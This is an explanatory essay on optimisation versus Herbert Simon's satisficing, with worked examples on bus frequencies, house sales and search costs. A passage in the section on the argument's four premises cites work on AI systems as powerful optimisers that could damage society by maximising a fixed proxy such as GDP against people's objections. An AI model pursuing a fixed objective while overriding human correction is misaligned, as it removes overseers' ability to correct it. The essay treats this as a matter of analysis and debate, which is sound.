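# Satisficing and optimising in human societies, and the risks of optimising a society against a fixed objective

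## What it means to optimise a society

To optimise is to choose an available option that scores at least as high as every other on a stated measure. Engineers optimise the shapes of aircraft and wind turbines, manufacturers optimise supply chains, and investors optimise the spread of their holdings. The modern practice grew out of military planning. The Ideas Letter's essay *The Cult of Optimization* describes the work of the mathematician George Dantzig, who was working on planning problems for the US Air Force at the Pentagon in 1947. Each problem had an enormous number of workable solutions, and commanders chose among them by experience and rules of thumb. Dantzig could find no direct link between the goals they stated and the actions they took. He proposed writing the goal as a formula, called the objective function, and letting an algorithm find the plan that scored best on it. By his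 own account, one only had to rename the rows and columns to apply the same method to an industry or an economy.

Optimising a society means deciding what makes it go well, finding a number to measure that, and choosing the laws and budgets that raise the number as high as possible. Some economists, philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to extend optimisation from an economy to a whole society, and a few think it is dangerous. Judging their case requires knowing what an optimiser needs before the search can begin.

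### The parts of an optimisation problem

*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) defines optimisation in terms of a set M of objects, each a possible state of whatever is under study, and a function f that ranks them all. To optimise is to choose an x in M such that f(x) ≥ f(m) for every m in M.

Optimising a society takes several steps. Someone has to list the options and build a model that connects each one to its outcome, since planners choose timetables and tax rates but care about what those lead to. The objective function then has to give every outcome a score, so that the planner can compare any two. After that, the planner can calculate which option to pick, namely one that no other outscores.

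Most real problems also come with constraints. In Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization*, the task is to minimise f₀(x) subject to f₁(x) ≤ b₁, f₂(x) ≤ b₂ and so on. The function f₀ is the objective, and a lower value is always better. (Maximising a benefit is the same as minimising its negative.) Each inequality is a constraint that a plan either meets or breaks, and a plan earns nothing extra for staying well inside the limit.

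Take a city deciding how often to run one bus route. Suppose that 160 people an hour turn up at the stops at random, that an hour of waiting costs each of them the equivalent of €10, and that each round trip costs the city €50. If n buses run each hour, the gap between them is 1/n hours and the average wait is half the gap. The total cost per hour, to the city and its passengers together, is then

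50n + (10 × 160)/(2n) = 50n + 800/n

Two buses an hour cost €500 in all, four cost €400, and eight cost €500 again. The optimum is four, or one bus every fifteen minutes. Asplund (2021), in *Optimal frequency of public transport in a small city*, derives the general formula, which transport economists call the square-root rule. The best frequency is √(vD/2c), where v is the value of an hour's waiting, D the number of passengers an hour and c the cost of a round trip. If demand halves, the best frequency falls by only about 30 per cent.

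The objective here includes both costs. If the city instead turned one of them into a constraint, the answer would change, even with the same town, passengers and buses. If it caps the average wait at ten minutes and minimises its own bill, it runs three buses an hour. If it caps the bill at €250 an hour and minimises waiting, it runs five. Both answers lie exactly on the limit, because only the limit stops the optimiser from going further. Without the cap on waiting, the city would minimise its bill by running no buses.

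Transport planners have developed much fuller versions. *Setting Frequencies on Bus Routes* (Furth and Wilson, 1981) allocates a city's buses across routes and times of day to maximise net social benefit, within limits on subsidy, fleet size and crowding. In its case study, the result differed a good deal from the existing allocation, and the recommended changes hardly depended on the exact parameters or objective. This supports optimising, because when the routes already exist, a planner with a slightly wrong objective may still get a sensible timetable. Yet few agencies seem to optimise frequencies this way. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017), they typically set frequencies by a maximum gap between buses and a maximum load, which are constraints with no objective. Asplund's contacts with regional authorities in Sweden indicated that those authorities do not use the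 square-root rule either.

The objective matters far more once the planner can redraw the routes. Human Transit's *Basics*, an introduction to transit planning, imagines a town with 18 buses. If the planner wants as many riders as possible, all 18 go to the busiest streets; waits are short, ridership is high, and some districts have no service. If the planner wants a stop near everyone, the buses spread out over every street, each route runs rarely, and few people ride. The two networks cost the same. An optimiser can find the best network for either goal, or for a policy that splits the service 60–40 between them, but *Basics* says "there is no technical answer" to which policy the town should adopt. Walker's *Purpose-driven public transport*, which introduced the distinction between the two goals, leaves that decision to elected officials because it is the type of value judgement they are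 paid to make.

### From a bus route to a society

When the thing being optimised is a society rather than a bus route, the objective is a social welfare function, a rule that scores states of the whole society by how good they are for its members. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes two standard kinds. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's wellbeing with equal weight. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the wellbeing of the worst-off person. If one policy leaves three people at wellbeing levels of 10, 10 and 1, and another leaves all three at 6, the first scores higher under the utilitarian rule (21 against 18) and the second scores higher under the Rawlsian rule (6 against 1). Either rule can serve as an objective function, and computation can't settle which to use. Both also need a complete ranking of the choices, which Korinek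 and Balwit call a strong assumption. The members of a society may agree that A is better than both B and C but have no shared view on how B compares with C.

A more practical problem is that nobody can observe wellbeing directly, let alone add it up across millions of people. Anyone who wants to optimise a society therefore has to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as income per head for prosperity, test scores for learning, or waiting times for the quality of a health service. Even the bus models use ridership as a proxy. The social benefits of transit in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes include mobility for people without cars, less congestion and less pollution, and the planner counts riders because these benefits tend to increase with ridership.

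Different proxies can lead to different mistakes. Asplund recounts that London Transport chose to maximise passenger miles within a fixed budget because a full welfare calculation seemed too complicated to be widely understood and supported. A mileage target may make long trips cheaper than short ones, even though long-distance passengers add more to crowding. A target for the number of trips may make short trips too cheap and fill buses with people who would otherwise have walked one stop.

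For whole countries, the usual proxy is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Carissimo and Korecki, who write about the limits of optimisation, attribute the appeal of such monetary goals to convenience, since money is easy to count and makes any action comparable with any other. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), a proposal for broader measures, accepts that GDP and productivity targets have driven substantial material progress but objects that they give an incomplete picture of human welfare. The objection is fair, but it does not show that pursuing GDP does harm, because an incomplete proxy is harmless as long as the things it leaves out improve as it rises.

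It then matters whether anyone can change the objective. A fixed objective is one the optimiser does not revise when people object or circumstances change. A city council that moves from a 60/40 split to an even one after a bad election may be optimising, but its objective is not fixed. Korinek and Balwit describe the opposite case, a perfect altruist who acts on society's preferences as the altruist perceives them. If the altruist misreads those preferences, or if people change their minds, the altruist becomes a dictator. They call this a significant risk where no democratic process can correct the error.

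Circumstances change, and societies have two features that make the changes hard to foresee. The first is that they are complex, in the rough sense that Herbert Simon, the American economist and political scientist, gave the word in 1962. They have many parts that interact in ways that are not simple, so it is hard to work out how the whole will behave from knowledge of the parts. Even in a bus network, ridership on one route depends on the service on competing and connecting routes, a dependence that the standard model for setting frequencies ignores.

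Societies are also open, meaning that things outside any boundary a modeller draws around them affect what happens inside. Chick (2004), in *On Open Systems*, uses criteria from the economist Sheila Dow to distinguish open systems from closed ones. In a closed system, the modeller can identify every relevant variable, tell which ones act from outside, and rely on the relations among them staying the same. An economy does not meet these criteria, because politics, history and values affect it and because people learn and invent. A new hospital, a jump in petrol prices or a rise in working from home can mean that a timetable that was optimal a year earlier no longer is.

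Modelling an open system can still be useful. Chick's main example is *The General Theory*, in which John Maynard Keynes holds some things constant to analyse one part of the economy, and later lets them vary. Chick defends such partial, provisional closures, which the theorist expects to lift. An optimiser with a fixed objective, however, keeps optimising as though the closure were permanent.

### The argument in four premises

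An alternative to optimising is satisficing, Simon's term for searching until an option meets set standards of acceptability and then stopping. A bus planner who will accept an average wait of up to ten minutes and a cost of up to €250 an hour can choose three, four or five buses, whichever number the planner considers first.

The case against optimising a society runs as follows.

1. Human societies satisfice. Their members and institutions mostly settle for arrangements that are good enough on the counts that matter to them.
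2. No single fixed objective can capture a society's welfare.
3. Maximising an incomplete proxy for welfare damages the things that the proxy leaves out.
4. People change their behaviour once somebody measures them, so a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose when it becomes a target, an observation that goes by the name of Goodhart's law.

Conclusion: an optimiser with a fixed objective is a danger to a society, and the more powerful the optimiser, the greater the danger.

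A weak optimiser tries a few options close to the way things are now, where experience suggests that the proxy and welfare rise together. A powerful one can search far beyond those options and act on what it finds. For example, a clerk told to raise bus ridership adds a few buses at rush hour. An authority that could also set fares, close car parks and decide where people live might raise ridership much further by making daily life impossible without long bus rides.

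Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up versions of this argument, since AI systems may become far more powerful optimisers than any ministry. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that training AI on the idea of endless economic growth creates a large existential threat. They want AI to satisfice instead, meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another. Their support for the contrast is thin. They find it harder to imagine a catastrophe from an AI tasked with securing enough for everyone within ecological limits than from one that maximises GDP, which is a reason to prefer the first task but doesn't show that it is safe. *Culture in the Code* (2026) states a strong form of premise 3, in which the pressure of optimisation itself pulls an objective away from the value behind it. *Toward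 AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) goes furthest, denying that society is something to optimise at all. It compares a society under a single evaluation function to a machine-learning model that fits its training data too closely and then fails on anything new.

Premise 2 means that the judgements people share fall short of the complete and lasting ranking that an optimiser needs. It should not be taken to mean that nobody can tell a better society from a worse one. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) accepts that no coherent, universally agreed social welfare function exists, but points out that life expectancy and material productivity have risen anyway, under institutions that let people get along without settling their disagreements.

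The four premises are separable, and the argument depends least on premise 1. If everyone in a society were a maximiser, a government that maximised children's test scores could still displace whatever the tests missed, and the parents would be quicker than anyone to work out how to game the tests. Premises 3 and 4 could therefore hold even if premise 1 were false. Premise 1 does give some reason to think that aiming for good enough is workable, since on this view societies already live that way. Losing premise 2 would weaken the argument more. If somebody did write down a complete and correct objective, it would omit nothing that optimisation could then damage, so premise 3 would not apply. The optimiser would still have to measure how well people were doing by that objective, though, and premise 4 would apply to those measurements.

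## How Simon defined satisficing

Simon first encountered the problem behind satisficing in a city budget. In 1934 and 1935 he studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds, a job that the school board shared with the public works department. Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the programme was for but argued constantly over how much to spend on maintaining the grounds and how much on supervising play. His economics textbooks recommended moving money from one activity to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. The two officials couldn't do that, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either. They also pictured playgrounds differently, one as a patch of green in a grey city and the other as a place where children played with adult help.

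Puzzles like this gave Simon the theme of his 1947 book, *Administrative Behavior*, and led him to the idea of bounded rationality, which is reasonable choice by someone with limited knowledge, time and computing power. Simon later said that the book described the idea mainly by how people fall short of perfect rationality. They don't know all their options, can't foresee events and can't work out all the consequences. In two papers, published in 1955 and 1956, he began to explain how such people do choose. Satisficing is the best-known part of his explanation, but bounded rationality is the wider idea, and Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, complains that readers often confuse the two.

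### What classical choice demands

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) begins with the economist's rational person, who has a set A of available actions and a set S of possible outcomes. Each action a can lead to any outcome in a subset Sₐ of S. A pay-off function V gives each outcome s a value V(s). In the most demanding version, the person also knows the probability Pₐ(s) that action a will lead to outcome s.

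Suppose a hot-dog seller has to order stock before knowing the weather. A small order earns €40 in sun or rain. A large order earns €120 in sun and loses €20 in rain. A seller who knows it will be sunny places the large order. A cautious seller may use the max-min rule, which picks the action whose worst outcome is best, and place the small one. A seller who puts the chance of sun at one half can maximise the expected pay-off, Σ V(s)Pₐ(s), by placing the large order, which has an expected pay-off of ½ × 120 − ½ × 20 = €50, against €40 for the small one.

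The rules are easy to apply here only because the example supplies everything they need. To use them, real people would have to describe every outcome exactly, which, as Simon noted, leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. They would also have to judge consistently which of any two outcomes is better, or that they are equally good. Unless they knew what each action would lead to, or planned only for the worst, they would need definite probabilities too. Simon's "first empirical proposition" was that there was no evidence that people do these computations in choices of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might do them better than the conscious mind. His own alternative rested on what he called casual empiricism, so the 1955 paper is best read as a hypothesis about how people choose.

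### A pay-off with two values

Simon's main simplification is to let V(s) take only two values, 1 if the outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. He gives the example of someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The standard an option must reach to be satisfactory is the aspiration level, a term Simon borrowed from psychology, where Kurt Lewin and others had studied how people set such standards.

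There is an obvious objection. An offer of $25,000 is better than one of $16,000, and a function that scores both as 1 hides the difference. Simon replied that offers for a house may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the two may never be on the table together. He added that a seller may care much less about extra dollars once the price is high enough, in which case two values are a fair approximation to the full scale. (An appendix derives the acceptance price that would maximise the expected sale price, for a seller who knows the probabilities of all future offers.)

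With two values, the search goes in two steps:

1. Find a set S′ of outcomes that are all satisfactory.
2. Find an action whose possible outcomes all lie inside S′.

A hot-dog seller who needs to earn €30 orders the small stock, which pays €40 in any weather, and stops looking. More information couldn't improve the choice, since a satisfactory outcome scores 1 and nothing scores higher. The seller doesn't have to estimate the chance of rain or decide whether a better forecast would be worth its price. But a seller who needs €50 has no satisfactory option, because the small order pays too little and the large one might lose money. Simon acknowledged that his procedure guarantees a satisfactory outcome if it finds an action, but doesn't guarantee that such an action exists or that there is only one.

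Simon thought chess players choose moves roughly as follows. White picks a move that seems to lead to a position, ten moves from now, that White recognises as clearly won, and then checks Black's replies. If one of them lets Black escape, White drops the move and tries another. White needs only to notice when a position changes from drawn to won, or from won to lost, which takes less judgement than scoring every position precisely. A player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without worrying whether another move also forces mate.

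Simon tested how much this reduces the work on two middle-game chess positions. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal continuations, or roughly 32 choices at every turn. He had to examine fewer than 100 continuations, but he chose both positions himself. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), an earlier draft for the RAND Corporation, he calls the positions combinations, a chess term for forcing sequences that leave the opponent few sensible replies. Quieter positions, with no clear win in sight, would probably have required him to examine many more continuations.

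The same distinction exists in linear programming, the method that George Dantzig developed for military planning. A plan is feasible if it stays within the given limits, and optimal if no other feasible plan scores higher. Suppose that a workshop has 100 workers and 60 tonnes of steel. A truck takes two workers and two tonnes, and a trailer takes two workers and one tonne. A plan for x trucks and y trailers is feasible if

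2x + 2y ≤ 100 and 2x + y ≤ 60

If a truck is worth 3 and a trailer 2, the best plan is 10 trucks and 40 trailers, worth 110. A planner who needs a value of only 90 adds a third inequality, 3x + 2y ≥ 90, and looks for any plan that meets all three. A plan for 20 trucks and 20 trailers, worth 100, meets them, so the planner can stop there without learning that 110 was possible.

Satisficing and optimising are quite close in this setting. The planner could find the best plan by raising the required value until no plan met it, then taking the last plan that had passed. A satisficer doesn't keep raising the value. Simon thought satisficing was enough for practical purposes, provided the planner could set the minimum "reasonably".

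### Several values, or several people

To use a single pay-off scale, even one with only two values, a chooser must be able to combine everything that matters into one verdict. Simon drops that requirement by replacing the single number V with a list, V₁, V₂ and so on. He names three uses for the list. In a group decision, each component is one member's pay-off. For one person, the components can be separate values, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. They can also be the different consequences that one uncertain action might have.

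In all three cases, he calls an outcome satisfactory if

Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i

where kᵢ is the aspiration level for component i. Nothing in the rule says how much of one component makes up for a loss in another.

Suppose that three friends are looking for a flat to share. Amir will pay at most €600 a month, Bea wants a commute of 30 minutes or less, and Carl wants a bedroom of at least 12 square metres. (For rent and commuting, less is better, so the inequality runs the other way.) They view four flats in this order:

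| Flat | Amir's rent | Bea's commute | Carl's bedroom | Acceptable to all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €450 | 55 minutes | 18 m² | No, too far for Bea |
| 2 | €640 | 10 minutes | 20 m² | No, too dear for Amir |
| 3 | €580 | 25 minutes | 12 m² | Yes |
| 4 | €560 | 25 minutes | 14 m² | Yes |

They take flat 3 and cancel the last viewing. To find the best flat, they would have had to decide how many euros of Amir's money a minute of Bea's time is worth, and how both compare with a square metre for Carl. There may be no good way to make that comparison, and the threshold rule lets them choose a flat without making it.

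It can also make them miss better options. Flat 4 is better than flat 3 for Amir and Carl and no worse for Bea, but they never see it. They also reject flat 2 over €40, when Bea and Carl might gladly have paid that for a ten-minute commute and a much larger room. A fixed threshold rules out such bargains unless somebody reopens it. Every member also has a veto, which is workable for three friends, but agreement becomes harder to reach as a group grows. If each of a hundred people independently had a 99 per cent chance of finding a plan acceptable, all of them would accept it only about 37 per cent of the time.

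The group case matters most for a society, and Simon wrote that nobody had treated it satisfactorily. He regarded game theory as the most ambitious attempt, and the weak welfare principles of economics as attempts to avoid the problem. His rule doesn't produce a social welfare function either. It separates the options everyone can accept from those somebody can't, without ranking the options within each set. An optimiser needs much more than that, but it may be about as much as people with different values can agree on.

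*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) extends the rule to options with uncertain results. Simon's two-step search accepts an action only if all its possible outcomes are satisfactory, a condition that almost no real action meets. The newer theory instead ranks options by their probability of meeting every standard at once. If a flat has a 10 per cent chance of being too noisy, a 20 per cent chance of being too damp and a 5 per cent chance of being both, the chance that it is neither is 1 − 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.05, or 75 per cent. This is more practical than requiring certainty, but it brings back the probabilities that Simon had wanted to do without.

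### How the standards move

If aspiration levels never changed, a satisficer could search forever and find nothing, or find several acceptable options and have no way to choose among them. Simon dealt with the second problem partly through the order of search. People often look at options one after another and take the first satisfactory one. When they sell a house, the market determines the order of the offers. Chess has no such fixed order, and Simon admitted he had no theory to predict which of two winning moves a player will look at first.

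The rest of his answer is that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. If the three friends view flats for two months without success, Amir's limit may rise to €650, and flats like number 2 will start to qualify. Lowering the standard after a failed search therefore tends to make some option satisfactory. If the first afternoon turns up six good flats, the friends will probably become choosier, and only one or two of the six may still qualify. Simon called this narrowing "near-uniqueness". He also called the principle vague, and he didn't specify how fast the standards move or whether they fall as readily as they rise.

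Simon also distinguishes the full set of available actions from the smaller set that a person considers. When nothing in the smaller set will do, the person may widen it, for example by looking in another district, before accepting less. Simon thought that more persistent people and other organisms rely more on widening the search and less on lowering the standard. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) uses this passage to work out what a computer model of a satisficing manager needs.

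Simon had tested this point informally. He gave students and friends a problem about a hot-dog stand, devised by the economist Franco Modigliani, in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin and nobody could compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the given options and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the uncertain event, much as the seller who needs €50 might look for a supplier who takes back unsold stock. Simon reported no numbers and described the exercise as in the spirit of crude empiricism.

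Adjusting aspiration levels carries a risk when the chooser is a whole society. People who have had little for a long time may come to expect little, and a policy can then meet everyone's aspiration level while leaving many of them badly off. On its own, Simon's mechanism explains only how people come to be satisfied, so anyone who wants to use thresholds in policy also has to decide whether people ought to be satisfied.

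### An organism in a maze

The 1955 paper deals mostly with the chooser. In the 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon asks how simple a creature's method of choosing can be if its surroundings have some helpful structure. He imagines an organism that needs only food. It wanders through a maze of branching paths, with food at a few of the branch points, and it can see a short way ahead and store a limited amount of energy. It walks to any food it sees, and otherwise picks a path at random and looks again. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* describes the organism's aspiration level as a minimum level of energy. The organism explores when its energy is below that level and rests when it is above.

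How likely is it to survive from one meal to the next? Let p be the share of branch points with food, d the number of paths leading on from each point, v the number of moves ahead that the organism can see, and H the number of moves it can make before it starves. Each move brings dᵛ new points into view. The chance that none of them has food is (1 − p) raised to the power dᵛ. To reach a meal in time, the organism has to see one within H − v moves, so its chance of survival is

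1 − (1 − p)^((H − v) × dᵛ)

Suppose that one point in 10,000 has food, four paths lead on from each point, and the organism sees five moves ahead. Each move brings 4⁵ = 1,024 new points into view, with about a 10 per cent chance that at least one has food. With reserves for 50 moves, the organism has a 99 per cent chance of surviving to the next meal, but at two meals a day it would last only about 50 days on average. With reserves for 100 moves, the risk of starving falls to about 1 in 17,000 per meal, and the average life rises to about 23 years. How far the organism can see matters even more. With reserves for 50 moves but sight of only four moves ahead, its chance of reaching the next meal would drop from 99 to 69 per cent. *4.3 Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of this model, likewise finds that vision matters when food is rare.

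The organism in this calculation never compares one meal with another or looks for the shortest route through the maze. It survives with adequate eyesight, a store of food and a simple rule. An organism that also needs water can keep a second reserve and look for whichever is running low, without working out how much water a meal is worth. Collins records in *Simon's Models of My Life* that Simon saw the paper as showing how simple mechanisms could meet several incommensurable needs at once. Simon also compared satisficing with natural selection, which requires survivors to be fitter than their losing competitors but not the fittest possible. This comparison also shows a limit of the model, because the organism in the maze has no competitors. If others were eating the same food, its search rule might no longer be good enough.

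Simon later turned the maze into a short story, "The Apple", which *a short story by herbert simon* (2020) reprints. A man named Hugo lives alone in a castle of long, windowless rooms with glass doors that open only one way. Some rooms contain a table with food. He can see through five or six doors, eats whatever he finds, and spends about three hours a day looking for food. Then one winter afternoon he walks past a meal because he would rather have white bread. His tastes grow to include ripe olives, caviar and certain murals. He records which wall colours lead to which foods and scores each day's meals, giving 10 or 15 points for each favourite food. In the end he is walking twenty or thirty miles a day, his scores are falling, and he is losing weight.

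The castle is no poorer, but Hugo's standards rose faster than his ability to meet them and were slow to come down. Simon's principle of adjustment doesn't rule this out. It's only a story, but it shows how a satisficer can end up about as badly off as an unsuccessful maximiser.

### Two ways to satisfice

By 1978, Simon was using "satisfice" more broadly. He told his Nobel audience that decision-makers can satisfice "either by finding optimum solutions for a simplified world ...". He thought neither approach was better in general, and that management science used both.

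Simon's example of a simplified world came from his work with Modigliani and others on factory planning. A company facing uncertain demand can keep its production and workforce steady if it holds enough stock, but stock costs money, and finding the best balance is mathematically very hard. The researchers assumed that all the costs were quadratic, meaning that doubling a deviation quadruples its cost. Under that assumption, the best decision rule is a simple linear formula, and the planner needs only the expected future sales rather than the full range of possibilities. The formula is exactly optimal if the assumption holds, but at best satisfactory in the real factory.

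By this definition, the planner who uses the square-root rule to schedule a bus every fifteen minutes is also satisficing. The planner has found the exact optimum for a town where passengers arrive at random and nothing else changes. Almost all practical optimisation would count as satisficing, as long as whoever uses the answer remembers that the model is simplified.

Anyone arguing against optimising a society needs to distinguish Simon's two ways of satisficing. A government that maximises welfare in a simplified model is satisficing in the first way if it treats the result as provisional and checks it against what the model omits. If it treats the model's optimum as the right answer for the real society, it is optimising, with all the risks that the argument attributes to optimising. A government that sets standards for things such as health, income and housing, and looks for any policy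 that meets them all, is satisficing in the second way.

### Experiments on individual choice

Testing whether people satisfice is harder than it may seem. Simon cited the economist Gary Becker, who did not oppose the classical theory but showed that many decision rules other than maximising lead people to buy less of something when its price rises. Economists had long treated this pattern as support for the view that people maximise. Suppose that households each have €20 to spend on bread and milk, and divide it at random. On average they spend €10 on bread, which buys five loaves at €2 each. If the price rises to €4, they buy an average of two and a half loaves, even though no household has maximised anything. Researchers therefore have to observe how people search for options to tell satisficers from maximisers.

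Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested Simon's model in the laboratory. Each option on a subject's screen was a sum written out in words, such as "seven plus four minus two", and was worth that many dollars. Lists contained 10, 20 or 40 options, and the sums were either short or long. When subjects simply chose an option, they missed the best one in about 7 per cent of the easiest problems and about 65 per cent of the hardest. In a second version, subjects could change their selection at any time over two minutes, and the computer paid them for the option selected at a randomly chosen moment. This gave them a reason to select the best option they had seen so far, so their changes recorded how they searched. Most subjects moved from worse options to better ones and stopped when they reached a certain value, as Simon's model predicts. That value varied systematically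 with the length of the list and the difficulty of the sums.

The experiment is good evidence for the stopping rule. It is less relevant to the rule for several values because, unlike the options facing Bea, Carl and Amir, each option was worth a single dollar amount, and the only difficulty was working it out.

Artinger and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market*, studied 628 used-car dealers in Germany and found that 97 per cent used a form of aspiration level. A dealer sets a starting price, keeps it for some weeks, and lowers it if the car hasn't sold. This is close to what Simon had suggested a house-seller without full information would do. Dealers adapted the starting price and the waiting time to local conditions, such as the number of competitors. Because the price depends on how long a car has been on the lot, a dealer may offer two nearly identical cars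 at different prices, which standard models of optimal pricing do not predict.

The dealers' habits don't show that they were earning less than they could. Artinger and Gigerenzer found some evidence that, with demand so uncertain, the simple rule earned more than the pricing strategy economic theory recommends. If so, a dealer seeking the highest profit might do well to adopt the rule, so it is hard to tell whether someone following it is satisficing or optimising.

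## Whether satisficing is only optimising with search costs

Many economists and philosophers doubt that satisficing is a separate way of choosing. On their view, a satisficer is a maximiser who takes search costs into account. A used-car dealer who accepts a good enough price, for example, may have worked out that waiting for a higher one would cost more than it brought in. If this view is right, premise 1 is much less interesting, because a society that settles for good enough is already optimising.

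### The best time to stop looking

In *The Economics of Information*, Stigler (1961) studied buyers who don't know which seller is cheapest. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same model of Chevrolet, with an average of $2,436 and a standard deviation of $42. Each extra dealer a buyer visits lowers the best price they can expect, but by a smaller amount each time. Stigler's rule is to search until the cost of looking further equals the expected saving. If the quotes follow a bell curve, his figures imply that the second visit saves about $24, the third $12 and the fourth $8. A buyer whose time and petrol cost $10 a visit should therefore stop after three, even though a cheaper car is probably for sale elsewhere. In a later passage that Cafe Hayek (2014) quotes, Stigler compares the cost of information to the fare from ignorance to omniscience, and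 adds that traders can seldom afford the whole trip.

Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many dealers to visit. A house-seller usually has to decide on one offer at a time, and the mathematics of that problem, optimal stopping theory, leads to a rule that looks even more like Simon's. *Applications*, a chapter on optimal stopping from UCLA's mathematics department, solves the case in which offers come independently from a known distribution and each costs the same to obtain.

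Take a house for which offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between €200,000 and €300,000. Each new offer costs the seller €2,000 in advertising and mortgage payments. To simplify the algebra, call the lowest possible offer 0 and the highest 1, so that the cost of an offer is c = 0.02. If the seller has an offer of r, the chance that the next one is better is 1 − r, and a better one is better by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more offer is therefore (1 − r)²/2. The seller should keep looking while this is more than c and stop when it is less, so the best stopping price solves

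(1 − r)²/2 = c, which gives r = 1 − √(2c)

With c = 0.02, r is 0.8, or €280,000. Only one offer in five is at least that high, so the seller needs five offers on average and spends €10,000 getting them. The accepted offer averages €290,000, which leaves €280,000 after costs, so the seller gains nothing, on average, by refusing an offer of exactly €280,000. If c is more than a half, the seller should take the first offer, however low.

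Now imagine a neighbour with an identical house who has never thought about probabilities. The neighbour wants €280,000 because it would pay for a flat by the sea, and takes the first offer of at least that much. The two sellers accept and reject the same offers, though the first seller is maximising and the neighbour is satisficing.

### What the seller has to know

Simon had worked out a version of this six years before Stigler's paper. In the appendix to his 1955 paper, a seller sets an acceptance price each day, takes the highest offer above it, and otherwise waits until the next day. The best acceptance price for any day is the amount the seller can expect to get by waiting and choosing well from then on. The seller can find it by starting with the last day and working backwards.

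Suppose the seller has three days, waiting is free, and one offer arrives each day, again between €200,000 and €300,000. On day three the seller must take whatever is offered, which will be €250,000 on average, so the acceptance price on day two is €250,000. Half of day two's offers beat that, and those average €275,000. A seller who reaches day two can therefore expect €262,500, which is the right acceptance price for day one.

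The calculation is short because the example supplies the odds. A seller who already has an acceptance price only has to compare offers with it. But Simon noted that the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the chances of different offers on every later day to compute the best acceptance price. He expected real sellers to start high, watch the offers and adjust their price until they got an acceptable offer, without calculating probabilities.

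Simon also considered the objection in its general form. If people could measure in money the value of what they find and the cost of finding it, one could work out how long they should keep searching. But he argued that people don't generally know these costs and have no weights for combining the different things that matter to them. Without such weights, the three friends looking for a flat can't work out whether another viewing is worth an afternoon.

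Later work has relaxed some of the mathematical requirements. Katriel (2025), in *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers*, lets offers arrive at random times before a deadline and finds the best policy from a simple differential equation, though the seller still has to know the distribution of offers. In *Optimal Strategies for Selling an Asset*, the seller starts out unsure of the distribution and revises an estimate of it after each offer. This answers part of Simon's complaint, but someone who learns from offers needs initial beliefs, and the usual models supply those as another known probability distribution. Stigler conceded, without solving the problem, that a buyer in a wholly new market has no idea how much prices vary, and so no idea how much searching is rational.

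In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Stigler had poured the theory of search "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". He allowed that satisficers who keep adjusting their aspirations might, in the long run, make the same choices as an optimiser who takes search costs into account, but he denied that they do so by working out the optimum.

### Deciding how long to decide

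Thinking also takes effort, and trying to account for that effort leads to a regress. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives the example of a choice between $100 and a prize that pays nothing if a 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The chooser can see the number and knows the rules, so there is no information left to find, but working out the answer takes effort. Whether it is worth the effort depends on how hard the computation will be, and the chooser may not know that either. A book of algorithms might help, but then the chooser has to decide whether to buy and read it. According to Supply Side Liberal's *Cognitive Economics*, deciding how long to spend on a decision is almost always harder than the decision itself. A maximiser who had to work that out first would never get to the original decision.

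Lipman thinks the regress has a solution. He starts with a model of the chooser's options, then adds every way the chooser could reduce the uncertainty about them, such as doing a computation. These additions bring new uncertainties, so he adds ways of reducing those too, and so on. He proves that if the sequence continues for long enough, possibly beyond any ordinary infinite list, it reaches a model to which another step adds nothing. That model contains every option, including every way of thinking further, and the chooser picks whichever seems best.

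The proof lets economists describe a person with limited powers of reasoning as a maximiser without contradicting themselves. It doesn't help the person, and Lipman doesn't suggest that anyone thinks through the sequence. Real people have to stop somewhere without having shown that it is the best place to stop. Pingle points out in *Boundedly Rational Decision-Making under Certainty and Uncertainty* that they can still reason about which methods suit which problems. Satisficing is one of the methods they can choose.

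### Telling the two accounts apart

Lipman's solution relies on the assumption that people choose whatever seems best to them. He holds that economists must assume this once they have correctly described how people see their options, because nothing else could explain people's choices. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he adds that we try to explain even the behaviour of lunatics in this way. But if every possible action counts as maximising something, then calling people maximisers does not help us predict what they will do.

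It is easy to redescribe a house sale as optimising with search costs. A seller who takes the first offer above €230,000 is maximising if each further offer would cost €24,500, and one who holds out for €295,000 is maximising if each costs €125. Every stopping price in the range of offers is optimal at some search cost, so the price alone is no evidence that the seller optimised. Economists can also save a theory by adding assumptions until it fits. Simon's example was the pay of top executives, which rises with the logarithm of company size. He could derive this from a custom of paying managers a fixed multiple of what their immediate subordinates earn, whereas deriving it from profit maximisation required special assumptions about the distribution of managerial talent.

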